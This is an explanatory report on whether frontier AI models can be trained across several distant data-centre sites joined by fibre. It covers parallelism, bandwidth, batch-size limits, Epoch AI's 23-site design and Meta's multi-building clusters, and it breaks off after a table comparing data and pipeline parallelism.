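# Training frontier AI models across several sites instead of one giant cluster

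## What a training run must exchange, and why it is usually held at one site

Developers train a large AI model on many thousands of specialised chips that all work on one computation. The chips exchange intermediate results throughout training, so companies have mostly put them at a single site, meaning one data centre campus whose chips share a local high-speed network. The leading US laboratories use the biggest sites. A follower (any developer, company or country that is behind those laboratories and has no site that large) may still have several mid-sized ones. Could it link them to train the model that a leader trains at one site?

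As of November 2026, the largest site by power is New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW), according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which the research institute compiles from satellite images, permits and company statements. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee can draw about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene about 824 MW, slightly more than the city of San Diego draws on average. The order of these top sites could be wrong, because Epoch AI expects only about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity and estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has just 7% as much.

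The largest site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power in September 2024 and about 760,000 in May 2026. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. The owner of a campus this size can use all its chips for one frontier run, a run that uses about as much computation as the largest of its time, or divide them among many jobs.

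### One training step

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, which is called the forward pass, and compare the predictions with the real text. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, then calculates which way and how far to move each parameter to reduce the error. The result is the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter, so its length depends on the size of the model and not on the size of the batch. The chips use the gradient to update the parameters, and the next step starts from the updated parameters.

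DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts this at about 235,000 updates, which have to happen one after another. More chips can shorten a step, but they cannot start the next one until the parameters have been updated.

### Dividing the work among chips

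In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch. The groups then combine their gradients and all apply the same update, so their copies stay identical. Training is synchronous when they do this after every step. A large site can take a larger share of the batch than a small one, but every group still waits for the slowest to finish.

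This is not enough for large models, which do not fit on one chip because the chip must store a gradient and the optimiser's running records for each parameter, as well as the parameter itself. Developers therefore split the model too, which they can do in three ways. Pipeline parallelism gives different chips different layers. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a layer across chips. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a pool of alternative sub-networks ("experts") and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. It places the experts on different chips.

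These methods differ greatly in how often the chips have to communicate. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the pattern. A microbatch here is a slice of the batch small enough for the chips to process in one go.

| Method | What the chips divide | When they communicate |
|---|---|---|
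| Data parallelism | The batch | Once per step, before the update |
| Pipeline parallelism | The layers | At each boundary between stages, for every microbatch |
| Expert parallelism | The experts | Before and after the experts in each such layer, for every microbatch |
| Tensor parallelism | The arithmetic inside a layer | Inside every layer, for every microbatch |

Fully sharded data parallelism, a common variant, requires chips to communicate more than once per step. Each chip saves memory by storing only a slice of the model, and it collects the rest of a layer from other chips shortly before using it. A hybrid version splits a full copy of the model within each separate group of chips, so a site could keep the frequent traffic internal and share only gradients with other sites.

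Even within a single building, engineers keep the busiest traffic on the shortest wires. For a test model of 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 Nvidia chips, Tao and colleagues cut the layers into eight stages and spread each stage's experts over the eight chips of one server. One full set of experts thus covers 64 chips, and the cluster holds eight sets. They left out tensor parallelism, partly because its traffic would have competed with the experts' traffic for the fast links inside each server. Training across distant sites extends the same ordering by keeping model parallelism inside each site and using data parallelism between sites.

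An all-reduce combines the gradients. In its ring form, each of *D* participants cuts its gradient into *D* pieces. The pieces travel round the ring, and each participant adds its own numbers as they pass, until each holds the finished sum of a different piece. The finished pieces then go round again until every participant has all of them. Each participant sends 2(*D* − 1)/*D* times the size of the gradient. That is one full gradient for two sites and 1.75 for eight, and it stays below two however many sites are added. More sites also mean more rounds, and each round adds travel time.

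### Bandwidth, latency and distance

Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second, and latency is how long a signal takes to arrive, however small the message. A developer can buy more bandwidth by laying more fibre or using more channels in existing fibre, but spending more reduces latency very little. Light travels through glass at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* puts the delay at 5 microseconds per kilometre. Hollow fibre, which some high-frequency traders use, removes only the slowdown caused by the glass.

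Network equipment also adds delay. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, the Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil points to the fixed time it takes to load and unload data at each connection, and longer routes have more connections. Epoch AI estimates that a switch that turns light into an electrical signal and back adds about 28 microseconds, the time light takes to travel through 5.6 km of fibre. On a campus, the equipment can add more delay than the distance does, but over 1,000 km the fibre alone adds 5 milliseconds one way, and the switches add little by comparison.

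The effect of a 5-millisecond delay depends on how many times it occurs in each training step. Suppose tensor parallelism splits each layer of a 100-layer model across two sites 1,000 km apart, with one exchange per layer in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. Each microbatch then needs 200 exchanges, which add one second of travel time. Extra bandwidth does not reduce this delay. Data parallelism between the same two sites needs only one round trip per step, which takes about 10 milliseconds. This difference is the main reason developers have kept training at one site. In a run that uses every form of parallelism, some traffic can travel long distances without slowing training much, but a lot of it cannot, and on a single campus developers don't have to separate the two.

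### Why a step cannot simply last longer

The gradient is the same size however large the batch is, so if each site processes ten times as much text between exchanges, a link one tenth as fast seems to be enough.

The obstacle is the critical batch size, an idea Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018. A larger batch gives a more precise estimate of which way to move the parameters, but past the critical size, adding text improves that estimate very little. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) explains that below this size, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps a model needs to reach a given quality, so the total amount of text stays about the same. Above it, a larger batch barely reduces the number of steps, so the model needs more text and more computation to reach the same quality.

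Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, a study from the chip company Cerebras, give the trade as a formula. If *D*<sub>min</sub> is the least text that can bring a model to a given quality, a batch of size *B* requires

*D* = *D*<sub>min</sub> × (1 + *B*/*B*<sub>crit</sub>).

At the critical batch size *B*<sub>crit</sub>, the run needs twice the minimum amount of text. At four times that size, it needs five times the minimum, and so 2.5 times as much computation, but the number of steps falls by less than 40%. A developer with scarce chips would therefore not increase the batch size this far to save on a network link.

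Both teams find that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of text the run uses and hardly depends on the size of the model. A run with a hundred times more text can therefore use batches ten times larger, but it still needs ten times as many steps. To finish in the same number of days, it must complete each step in a tenth of the time. Epoch AI extrapolates the rule of Bergsma and colleagues to an imagined run on 2,000 trillion tokens and gets batches of 1.1 billion tokens and 1.8 million steps, which leaves about 4.8 seconds per step if the run lasts 100 days. The 235,000 steps of DeepSeek-V3, spread over the same 100 days, would leave 37 seconds each. More training data thus makes the link between sites harder to build, even if the model stays the same size.

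The 4.8-second figure is uncertain, partly because Bergsma and colleagues tested their laws only on models of up to a few billion parameters. Definitions of the critical batch size also differ. Zhang and colleagues set it where a run needs 20% more text than the ideal, rather than 100% more, which makes it about five times smaller under the formula above. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical size at successive points in the training of two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They started short runs from saved copies of each model, with different batch sizes, and looked for the size at which quality began to suffer. The critical size was near zero at the start, rose quickly, and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or some 17 million tokens. They say it is unclear whether this pattern would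 produce the square-root rule. By starting with small batches and doubling them as the critical size rose, they trained the smaller model to slightly better quality in 43% fewer steps, which over a long link would mean 43% fewer exchanges.

*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) argues that the original theory no longer fits the way developers schedule the learning rate. It derives a new relation between text and steps, in which one batch size uses the least text. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) keeps the older warning that the largest batch the hardware allows can be a poor choice. Researchers disagree about where the ceiling on batch size lies, so five seconds is best read as a plausible order of magnitude for a very large run.

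### A worked example

If two sites each hold a copy of a model with 100 billion parameters, each must send the other its gradient at every step. With 16 bits per entry, the gradient is 1.6 terabits, or 200 gigabytes. If a step lasts 5 seconds, the link must carry 320 gigabits per second (Gbps) in each direction. The required rate is the number of parameters times the bits per entry, divided by the seconds in a step. One standard type of optical channel carries 800 Gbps, so this traffic is manageable for a company with its own fibre.

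That figure is a minimum, though, because it spreads the transfer over the whole step. A synchronous run cannot do that, since no gradient exists until the backward pass begins. Engineers can send the last layer's gradient while the chips still work on the earlier layers, so that part of the transfer overlaps with computing. Without any overlap, the chips sit idle until the exchange ends, and a developer who accepts a 5% delay (the target in Epoch AI's calculation) has a quarter of a second for it. Sending the same 1.6 terabits in that time requires 6.4 terabits per second, twenty times the minimum. Real requirements fall between the two figures, depending on how well the engineers overlap sending with computing.

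Adding chips raises the bandwidth requirement. With the batch already at its useful limit, doubling the chips at both sites halves the step time, so the link has to carry 640 Gbps. Mixture-of-experts models also need more bandwidth for the arithmetic they do. The chips do arithmetic only for the experts each token is routed to, but the sites exchange gradients for every expert, even those that received no tokens. In the 1.2-trillion-parameter test model of Tao and colleagues, a token uses less than 5% of the parameters, so the model sends about twenty times as much data per unit of useful arithmetic as one that uses all its parameters for every token. A smaller model trained on more text needs less bandwidth because it has a smaller gradient and a higher critical batch size, so a follower with low-bandwidth links might well prefer it.

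The two sites could instead share one copy of the model, with half the layers at each, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. With a batch of 63 million tokens and 10,000 numbers per token crossing between the sites, a reasonable width for a model of this size, each step would send about 10 terabits forward and the same amount back. That is six times the traffic of the gradient exchange in each direction. Smaller batches would narrow the gap, and pipeline parallelism has the advantage that no site needs room for the whole model. Data parallelism is the natural choice for sites large enough to hold a copy.

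A typical home internet connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, so sending the 1.6 terabits in the example would take 7.4 hours after 5 seconds of computing. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, Epoch AI estimates about 8 days per update, assuming 32 bits per entry and counting both sending and receiving. At that rate, a run of 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years, or more than 2,500 years at 16 bits per entry. Epoch AI uses the figure to show how slow naive data parallelism would be over such links. Projects that do train over the internet use other methods, above all exchanging data far less often.

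### Three arrangements

The term "decentralised training" covers setups with very little in common, and much of the disagreement about it comes from people switching between them in the middle of an argument.

A run split across neighbouring buildings differs least from a run in one building. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre when they have the same owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 km apart. Light travels 10 km through fibre in 50 microseconds. Google used data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. Epoch AI suspects there were two to four, perhaps all on one campus. This report treats such buildings as one site if they share a local high-speed network. Epoch AI also groups buildings that have no network between them, so a data centre's high place in the power ranking does not prove that all its chips can work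 on one run.

The industry calls it "scale-across" when one training job runs over private fibre between sites hundreds or thousands of kilometres apart. One company, or a few under contract, controls the sites and the cable, so they can buy whatever bandwidth the gradient exchange requires and reserve it for training. Data still takes time to travel between the sites, but this delay is small compared with a training step of several seconds, as long as only gradients are sent.

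Separately owned machines on the public internet lack the bandwidth for this exchange and are not under common control. Epoch AI estimates that even a 10 Gbps business line with 100 milliseconds of latency can exchange gradients within a second only for models of up to about 560 million parameters. Sending the 1.6 terabits of the worked example over that line would take 160 seconds. The machines also differ in speed and drop out without warning, and their owners have no particular reason to trust one another. Epoch AI expects engineers to cope with the uneven hardware and the lack of trust, and considers bandwidth the more important problem. The best-known remedy for limited bandwidth is DiLoCo, in which each copy of the model trains alone for up to several hundred steps before the copies merge.

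## The case for keeping a frontier run at one site

A developer who keeps the whole run at one site can give every chip a fast connection and doesn't need a method like DiLoCo. The first argument for this is physical, since even the best local networks have trouble supplying very large runs with data. The other arguments concern engineering, the freedom to change training methods later, and what the developers with the most money have chosen to build.

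### Why adding chips eventually stops helping

In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a run can become before its chips spend too much of their time moving data. They measured size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. Testing this directly would take millions of chips, so they wrote a simulator that searches for the fastest way to combine the forms of parallelism on a given cluster.

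If a run must finish in three months, a hundred times more computation requires about a hundred times more chips. Each chip then gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of the arithmetic in a language model. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that smaller pieces require more data movement per operation. Multiplying two square matrices with *d* rows takes about 2*d*³ operations, while the chip reads and writes only about 3*d*² numbers. Halving *d* cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so the chip moves twice as much data per operation. When an H100 works with 8-bit numbers, memory speed limits it if the matrices have fewer than about 900 rows. The links between servers are slower than memory, so a server with eight H100s needs a much larger piece, a block of the layer at least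 about 26,000 numbers on each side.

A bigger model has bigger matrices, but they grow more slowly than the computation needed to train it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation, so computation grows with the square of the parameter count. Some of that growth goes into extra layers and training steps, which the chips have to work through in order. Engineers can divide the work among chips only across the width of the layers and across the batch.

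With H100s, once a run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or a model of roughly 15 trillion parameters, utilisation (the share of the chips' theoretical computing power that a run turns into training) falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. A developer can still go further by adding chips, though each does less and less work. The absolute limit is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, where unavoidable delays between operations fill the whole three months. Newer chips do not necessarily help. The older A100 has a slightly higher 80% threshold than the H100, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because Nvidia increased the speed of arithmetic more than the speed of memory and networks.

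No site is close to this limit yet. At 40% utilisation, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months would need about 6 million H100s, eight times the capacity of the largest site in May 2026. If the largest site's capacity keeps doubling every seven months, one site would reach this size in early 2028.

Losses from communication appear much earlier if engineers divide the work badly. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 2,048 H100s in one cluster, using fully sharded data parallelism. Between 128 and 2,048 chips, the rate at which each chip processed text fell by 37%, while its power draw fell by only 6%. When they held the batch at 32 documents and went from 16 chips to 256, utilisation fell from 40% to less than 15%. The models and batches were small, and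 the team recovered some of the loss by adding model parallelism, which shrinks the groups of chips that have to collect parameters from one another. The measurements still confirm that communication can slow training even on good local networks.

### What moves the limit

In the simplified calculation, the limit grows with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. Doubling either the batch size or the length of the run quadruples the limit. Epoch AI notes that runs rarely last more than six months, because the hardware and methods go out of date.

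The table gives the limit for a three-month run on H100s under different assumptions. The model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between chips in the same server.

| Assumption | Limit in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speeds between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both of these improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |
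| Batches grow as Zhang and colleagues found | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Batches grow as Bi and colleagues found | 3 × 10³³ |

Batch size affects the limit most. In the baseline, it grows with the sixth root of the run's computation, a rate Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived from the theory of McCandlish and colleagues. The measurements of Zhang and colleagues imply growth closer to the fourth root, which raises the limit more than a hundredfold. Bi and colleagues (2024), at DeepSeek, reported about the cube root, which raises it more than a hundred-thousandfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call the highest figure "rather optimistic".

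Later evidence favours the middle figure, because Bergsma and colleagues found nearly the same rule as Zhang and colleagues using a different model design and training schedule. The sixth-root rule gives batches of about 27 million tokens at the baseline limit, but DeepSeek-V3 already used 63 million in a run thousands of times smaller. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow larger batches for such models. If the limit is near 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, developers will probably run out of money before reaching it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that even 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

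The shape of the model matters too. Wider models with fewer layers leave more work to divide, but there is little research on how much quality they lose. Developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Recent open models use up to 480 per active parameter (one used to process a given token), according to Epoch AI. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect this to make delays worse, because a smaller model trained for longer has less to divide and takes more steps. But more text allows larger batches. When Bergsma and colleagues trained with large batches, a 266-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter beat a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20, in both time and computation. The ranking reverses if they assume that engineers can split a model among chips without loss, which is not possible across distant sites.

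### What distance adds

All of these limits apply within a single site. Adding a second site does not raise them, because the extra chips have to share the same batch and the same layers. The next question is whether the distance between sites makes the limits tighter.

Distance makes delays much worse for the traffic within one copy of the model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow about 9 microseconds of delay for each matrix multiplication, counting both the chip and the network, and light travels only 1.8 km through fibre in that time. The hardware improvements in the table therefore require chips that are close together. This is the best physical argument for a large, dense site, because a developer who wants to raise the limit a thousandfold or more through hardware needs both shorter delays and faster links, and can get neither over hundreds of kilometres.

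With 100 layers and batches of 4 million tokens, a run at the baseline limit has about 34 copies of the model, each spread over tens of thousands of chips. If every site holds whole copies, the distance between sites affects only the gradient exchange between copies.

The effect of distance again depends on the batch size. With a batch of 27 million tokens, each step of a run at the baseline limit lasts about 0.8 seconds. If exchanging gradients between two sites 1,000 km apart may add at most 5% to each step, the exchange has to finish in 40 milliseconds. The round trip takes 10 milliseconds, which leaves 30 to send more than 200 terabits. Under the batch rule of Bergsma and colleagues, a step would last about 12 seconds, and the exchange could take 600 milliseconds. Distance therefore requires a lot of bandwidth and adds a small delay, but neither rules out training across several sites.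 A follower's run would also be well below the limit and have a smaller gradient to send.

### Engineering across several sites

Epoch AI considers training across distant sites feasible, but it expects companies to prefer one campus because it is simpler. Each long link adds a point of failure, and in a synchronous run a failure at one site stops the others too. The sites must have their chips free at the same time and finish their shares of the batch together. If one site loses servers, engineers must redistribute the work or let the other sites wait. They also have to coordinate checkpoints, the saved copies from which a run restarts. Faults are also harder to find, because a slow step looks the same at every site, whether the cause is a chip, a switch or a damaged cable 500 km away.

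Researchers from Ohio State University described similar difficulties at the Supercomputing 2026 conference. According to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, congestion, lost packets and waiting for synchronisation can all slow a linked cluster, so two large clusters with a fast connection do not necessarily behave like a single cluster. Some of these problems are probably minor on private fibre. Epoch AI calculates that a 4,800 km network with a low error rate would resend about one packet per exchange, adding about a millisecond.

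Using several sites also adds construction work, because each needs its own permits, under its own local rules, and its own supply of skilled workers and materials. The fibre between sites is cheap compared with the data centres, but it needs further permits, which Epoch AI expects to be complex when the route crosses state lines. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much all this adds to the cost of a frontier run. A leading laboratory could hire more engineers, but one that is behind might find these costs harder to bear than the price of the fibre.

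### Keeping options open

A developer can run any method designed for distant sites on a single campus, where it will usually work better. But a developer with several smaller sites could not use a method at full scale if it needed constant communication among all the chips. Epoch AI therefore calls centralised training more "future-proof". It thinks current trends, such as generating synthetic training data and using more reinforcement learning, suit scattered sites well, but a new advance could reverse this.

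A single site can use training methods that need too much communication for scattered sites, and this flexibility matters because a data centre outlasts several generations of methods. The move to mixture-of-experts models was a mild example of a shift towards heavier communication, since it increased the gradient traffic for each unit of useful arithmetic. Still, the argument depends on how likely a communication-heavy breakthrough is, and on how much better it would be than the methods scattered sites can use. Even after such a breakthrough, the chips at scattered sites would keep some value, because each site could still train smaller models or serve users.

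A developer unsure which training method will win has a reason to build one big campus. But a campus can grow only until it runs out of power or land, while a network can grow by adding sites. That gives developers who are unsure how much computing power they will need a reason to learn how to link several sites.

### What developers choose to build

The developers with the most choice have chosen large sites, such as New Carlisle and Microsoft's Wisconsin site. The data centre company Crusoe says it designed a 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming to grow to 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) finds that proposals for data centres and campuses above 100 MW continued at record levels in the first half of 2026. North America's share of the proposed power fell from 80% to 64%, partly because developers announced more gigawatt campuses in Europe, the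 Middle East and Africa. Many of these proposals may never be built, but they don't suggest that developers are losing interest in big sites.

Single sites may also keep up with the growth of training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that the largest run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, if trends hold. At the current rate of doubling, one site would have that many by about mid-2027.

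This behaviour shows that companies find a gigawatt in one place worth having when they can get it, but not that they would refuse to link sites if they couldn't. Their reasons may also have little to do with training, since a large campus also serves users and runs many smaller jobs. The same companies are preparing to link sites. Tom's Hardware reports that Google designed its Virgo network for jobs too large for one data centre. Microsoft wants to connect its large sites, including the one in Wisconsin, for distributed training.

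For followers, the evidence is weaker still. The small size of Huawei's site at Horinger is little evidence of which design Huawei would prefer. What leaders build is evidence that one site is better for a follower that can get one, but the follower's actual choice may be between several linked sites and a much smaller run.

### Power, permits and the grid

Even leaders may not be able to keep enlarging their campuses. In the United States, a request to connect 200 MW or more to the grid takes over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI. The strongest American transmission corridors carry 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, so a 10-gigawatt campus would need major new lines. China, India and the EU do have some direct-current lines that carry more than 10 gigawatts. Among gas power plants with unused capacity, the largest Epoch AI found, in Maryland, had about 800 MW to spare. Utilities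 also hesitate to build expensive connections for one customer that might go bankrupt, and a single load of many gigawatts can destabilize the surrounding grid.

Developers have so far found ways round the queue for grid connections. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over one year to 3.6 years for the sites in Epoch AI's database. Even the slowest takes less time than the 55-month wait for a grid connection. This is partly because companies generate their own power at first, as xAI did at Colossus. Epoch AI regarded this as a stopgap and knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power. That may have changed, because the largest proposals Uptime Intelligence counted in early 2026 rely entirely on off-grid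 generation.

Epoch AI expects companies to get as much power as they can at each site and to link sites only when they have to, mainly at totals above 10 gigawatts. It had expected single sites to reach up to about a gigawatt, which the New Carlisle site has already passed. A company behind the frontier could need to link sites at a much smaller total if its local grid is weaker or it can't afford its own power plant.

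Five 200 MW sites would each face the same 55-month process as a single 1 GW site, so splitting a campus does not by itself avoid the queue. Splitting saves time only if the sites are smaller than 200 MW or are built where the grid already has spare capacity. Norris and colleagues (2025), whom Epoch AI cites, found that the United States has 76 GW of such capacity if data centres cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year, when demand peaks.

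## The case for joining distant sites by dedicated fibre

Spare power of this kind exists in many separate places, so a developer could build a mid-sized data centre at each and run one training job across all of them. Training would stay synchronous, and the developer would buy enough bandwidth to handle the distance. The plan depends on how much the fibre costs and how well synchronous training works over long links. Epoch AI has estimated the cost of the fibre in detail. The evidence about long links comes mostly from companies that build or sell them, and much of it covers short distances.

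### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI designed a training run that would draw 10 gigawatts, about ten times the power of the largest site today. It picked 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of fibre would join data centres, one near each plant. The data centres would hold about 51,000 Nvidia server racks with 3.7 million chips in total. At 30% utilisation, the chips could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest run at the time.

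The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and uses 4 trillion of them for each token. Epoch AI calculated that its training run on 2,000 trillion tokens would use batches of 1.1 billion tokens, with each step taking about 4.8 seconds.

Epoch AI's target of a 5% delay leaves about a quarter of a second per step for exchanging gradients. To save time, the sites send pieces of the gradient both ways round the ring at once. Each link then carries about one full gradient in each direction, and the pieces travel the length of the ring only once. With links of 6 petabits per second (Pbps), or 6,000 terabits per second, the exchange just fits within the quarter-second.

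| Part of the exchange | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the gradient (72 trillion entries of 16 bits) | about 1.15 petabits |
| Time to send it over a 6 Pbps link | about 190 ms |
| Time for light to travel 4,800 km of fibre | 24 ms |
| Delay in the switches of 23 sites | less than 1 ms |
| Total | about 220 ms |

A 100-day run would therefore take at most 105 days. This figure doesn't account for sending part of the gradient while the chips are still computing, which would shorten the run.

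A 6 Pbps link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large cable under the Atlantic, but on land this much bandwidth is cheap. Burying a cable along a highway costs about $53,000 per km. One pair of fibres can carry 64 channels of 800 Gbps, so each link needs about 120 pairs, which add only $6,700 per km. The whole ring costs about $290 million, and 240 switches at each site add another $120 million. Epoch AI compares the total of $410 million with about $90 billion for building the data centres and $150 billion for the racks, so the network adds less than 1% to the cost of construction.

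The delay could cost more than the network. If the racks last four years, they lose about $100 million in value per day, so five extra days cost about $500 million. A developer might well therefore buy more than 6 Pbps. More bandwidth could shorten the exchange towards 25 ms, the limit set by travel time.

Much of the grid's capacity is needed only for short peaks in demand and sits idle for the rest of the year. A run on many sites could also help the grid meet these peaks. When demand peaks in one region, the site there can take a smaller share of each batch and use less power, while the other sites carry on.

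### What the design leaves out

The design is an illustration, and Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would lend so much capacity. The design also assumes that coordinating the chips inside each site is a solved problem. That is a big assumption for a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline, data movement starts to slow H100s at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The design's large batches would raise that limit, but nobody has trained with batches of a billion tokens.

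The bandwidth needed also depends on the batch size. If the largest useful batch were a quarter of what Epoch AI assumes, each step would last 1.2 seconds and the same exchange would add 18% to the step time instead of 5%. To bring that back to 5%, the developer would need more than five times the bandwidth, because travel time would take 24 of the 60 ms available.

The calculation also leaves out breakdowns, and Epoch AI doesn't estimate how many days a run on 23 sites would lose to them. For a synchronous run, those losses could easily exceed the 5% for communication.

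Epoch AI's estimate of the network's price is probably too low. Its equipment list omits optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light for each channel. A 6 Pbps link needs 7,500 of them at each end, or about 345,000 for the ring. If each cost $10,000, they would add $3.5 billion, more than eight times Epoch AI's total. Epoch AI also left out amplifiers, which it expects to cost only $500 to $1,000 per km. That seems low for a cable with 240 fibres, since each fibre needs its own amplification. But bandwidth would still be affordable, because even a network that cost ten times Epoch AI's estimate would add less than 5% to the price of building the data centres, and under 2% once the racks are included.

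### What a follower would need

A follower's run would be much smaller than this one. Suppose two sites 1,000 km apart train a model like DeepSeek-V3, and each holds a full copy. The model's gradient is 10.7 terabits. In a 100-day run with 37-second steps, allowing a 5% delay per step gives the sites 1.8 seconds to exchange gradients, so they need about 6 terabits per second (Tbps). Eight standard channels can carry that, and one pair of fibres has room for 64.

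The bandwidth a training run needs grows more slowly than its computation. If the parameters and the text both grow tenfold, training takes a hundred times more computation, which would put it at roughly the scale of Grok 4. The gradient becomes ten times larger. Under the square-root rule of Bergsma and colleagues, the batch grows only about threefold, so the run needs about three times as many steps, and each must take about a third as long for the run to still finish in 100 days. The link must then carry about 185 Tbps, 32 times as much as before, which takes four pairs of fibres.

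Digging a new 1,000 km route would cost about $53 million at Epoch AI's rate, and a follower that needs only a few fibres could rent them in an existing cable. The chips for the training run would cost far more. If a follower can get private fibre, bandwidth is unlikely to stop it from training across distant sites.

### Training across neighbouring buildings

Companies already run very large jobs across several buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and Harvard, reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several. Meta has since kept running jobs of that size across buildings, and the paper reports high utilisation but gives no figure.

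The links between these buildings are roughly 10 km long. They can carry between an eighth and a third of what the chips would send if they all sent at full speed (an oversubscription of 1:8 or 1:3). This causes little trouble, because only 11.3% of the traffic crosses between buildings. Ninety-nine percent of that traffic arrives within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building.

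Meta does this by matching each form of parallelism to a network. It keeps tensor and expert parallelism within a zone, a part of a building with its own fast network. Pipeline parallelism runs between zones, and data parallelism runs between buildings. Most of the traffic between buildings is sent during computation, so it doesn't hold up training.

The cluster was probably the one Meta assembled from existing data centres. Converge Digest reports that Meta emptied five data centres and quadrupled the network capacity to build a cluster of 129,000 H100s, and that it dug new trenches for fibre even though the buildings stood side by side.

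Llama 4 made the approach look bad. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls the model's release disastrous. But there is little reason to blame the network, since Li and colleagues describe methods that are mathematically equivalent to training on a single cluster. With these methods, a poor link would slow the run without making the model worse.

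Google trained Gemini 2.5 using data parallelism between buildings. From the model's release date and the usual length of training runs, Epoch AI estimates that Google used between 2 and 20 pods, each with 8,960 of its TPU chips, and that they drew 20 to 200 MW. Several single sites now have far more power than that, so Gemini 2.5 is evidence that a run can span buildings, but not that Google lacked the power to train it in one place.

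Meta is now applying the method on a larger scale at Prometheus, its cluster in New Albany, Ohio. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a layer of switches, called backend aggregation, that sits above the buildings' own networks and can join buildings whose internal networks work differently. Techstrong IT repeats Meta's figure of 16 to 48 Pbps for each pair of regions the layer connects, at least two and a half times the capacity of the links in Epoch AI's design. A large company is therefore prepared to build petabit links. But the buildings at Prometheus are all in one region, where cable routes are short.

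*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, October 2026) credits Meta's Prometheus cluster with making the company's new Muse models possible. According to Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta* (2026), the first phase is complete, and Meta used it to train Muse Wonder and Wonder Full. The cluster has several hundred thousand chips, and Meta plans to reach about a million. These reports don't establish how many buildings any one training run used.

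The finished cluster will also mix hardware. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* lists two generations of Nvidia racks and a third that Meta plans to add. Engineers have to give the older chips a smaller share of the work, or the newer ones will sit idle until the older ones finish. Another company that followed Meta and linked sites built in different years would face the same problem.

### Which traffic should cross the long link

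Meta and Epoch AI put data parallelism on the longest links, but several other groups recommend pipeline parallelism for distant sites. Li and colleagues compared the two methods on small clusters and in simulations.

| Model | Chips | Links between buildings | Faster choice for those links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 17 billion parameters | 64 | 1:16 | Data parallelism, by 28% |
| Mixture of experts, 40 billion parameters, 128 experts | 128 | 1:16 | Pipeline parallelism, by 49% |
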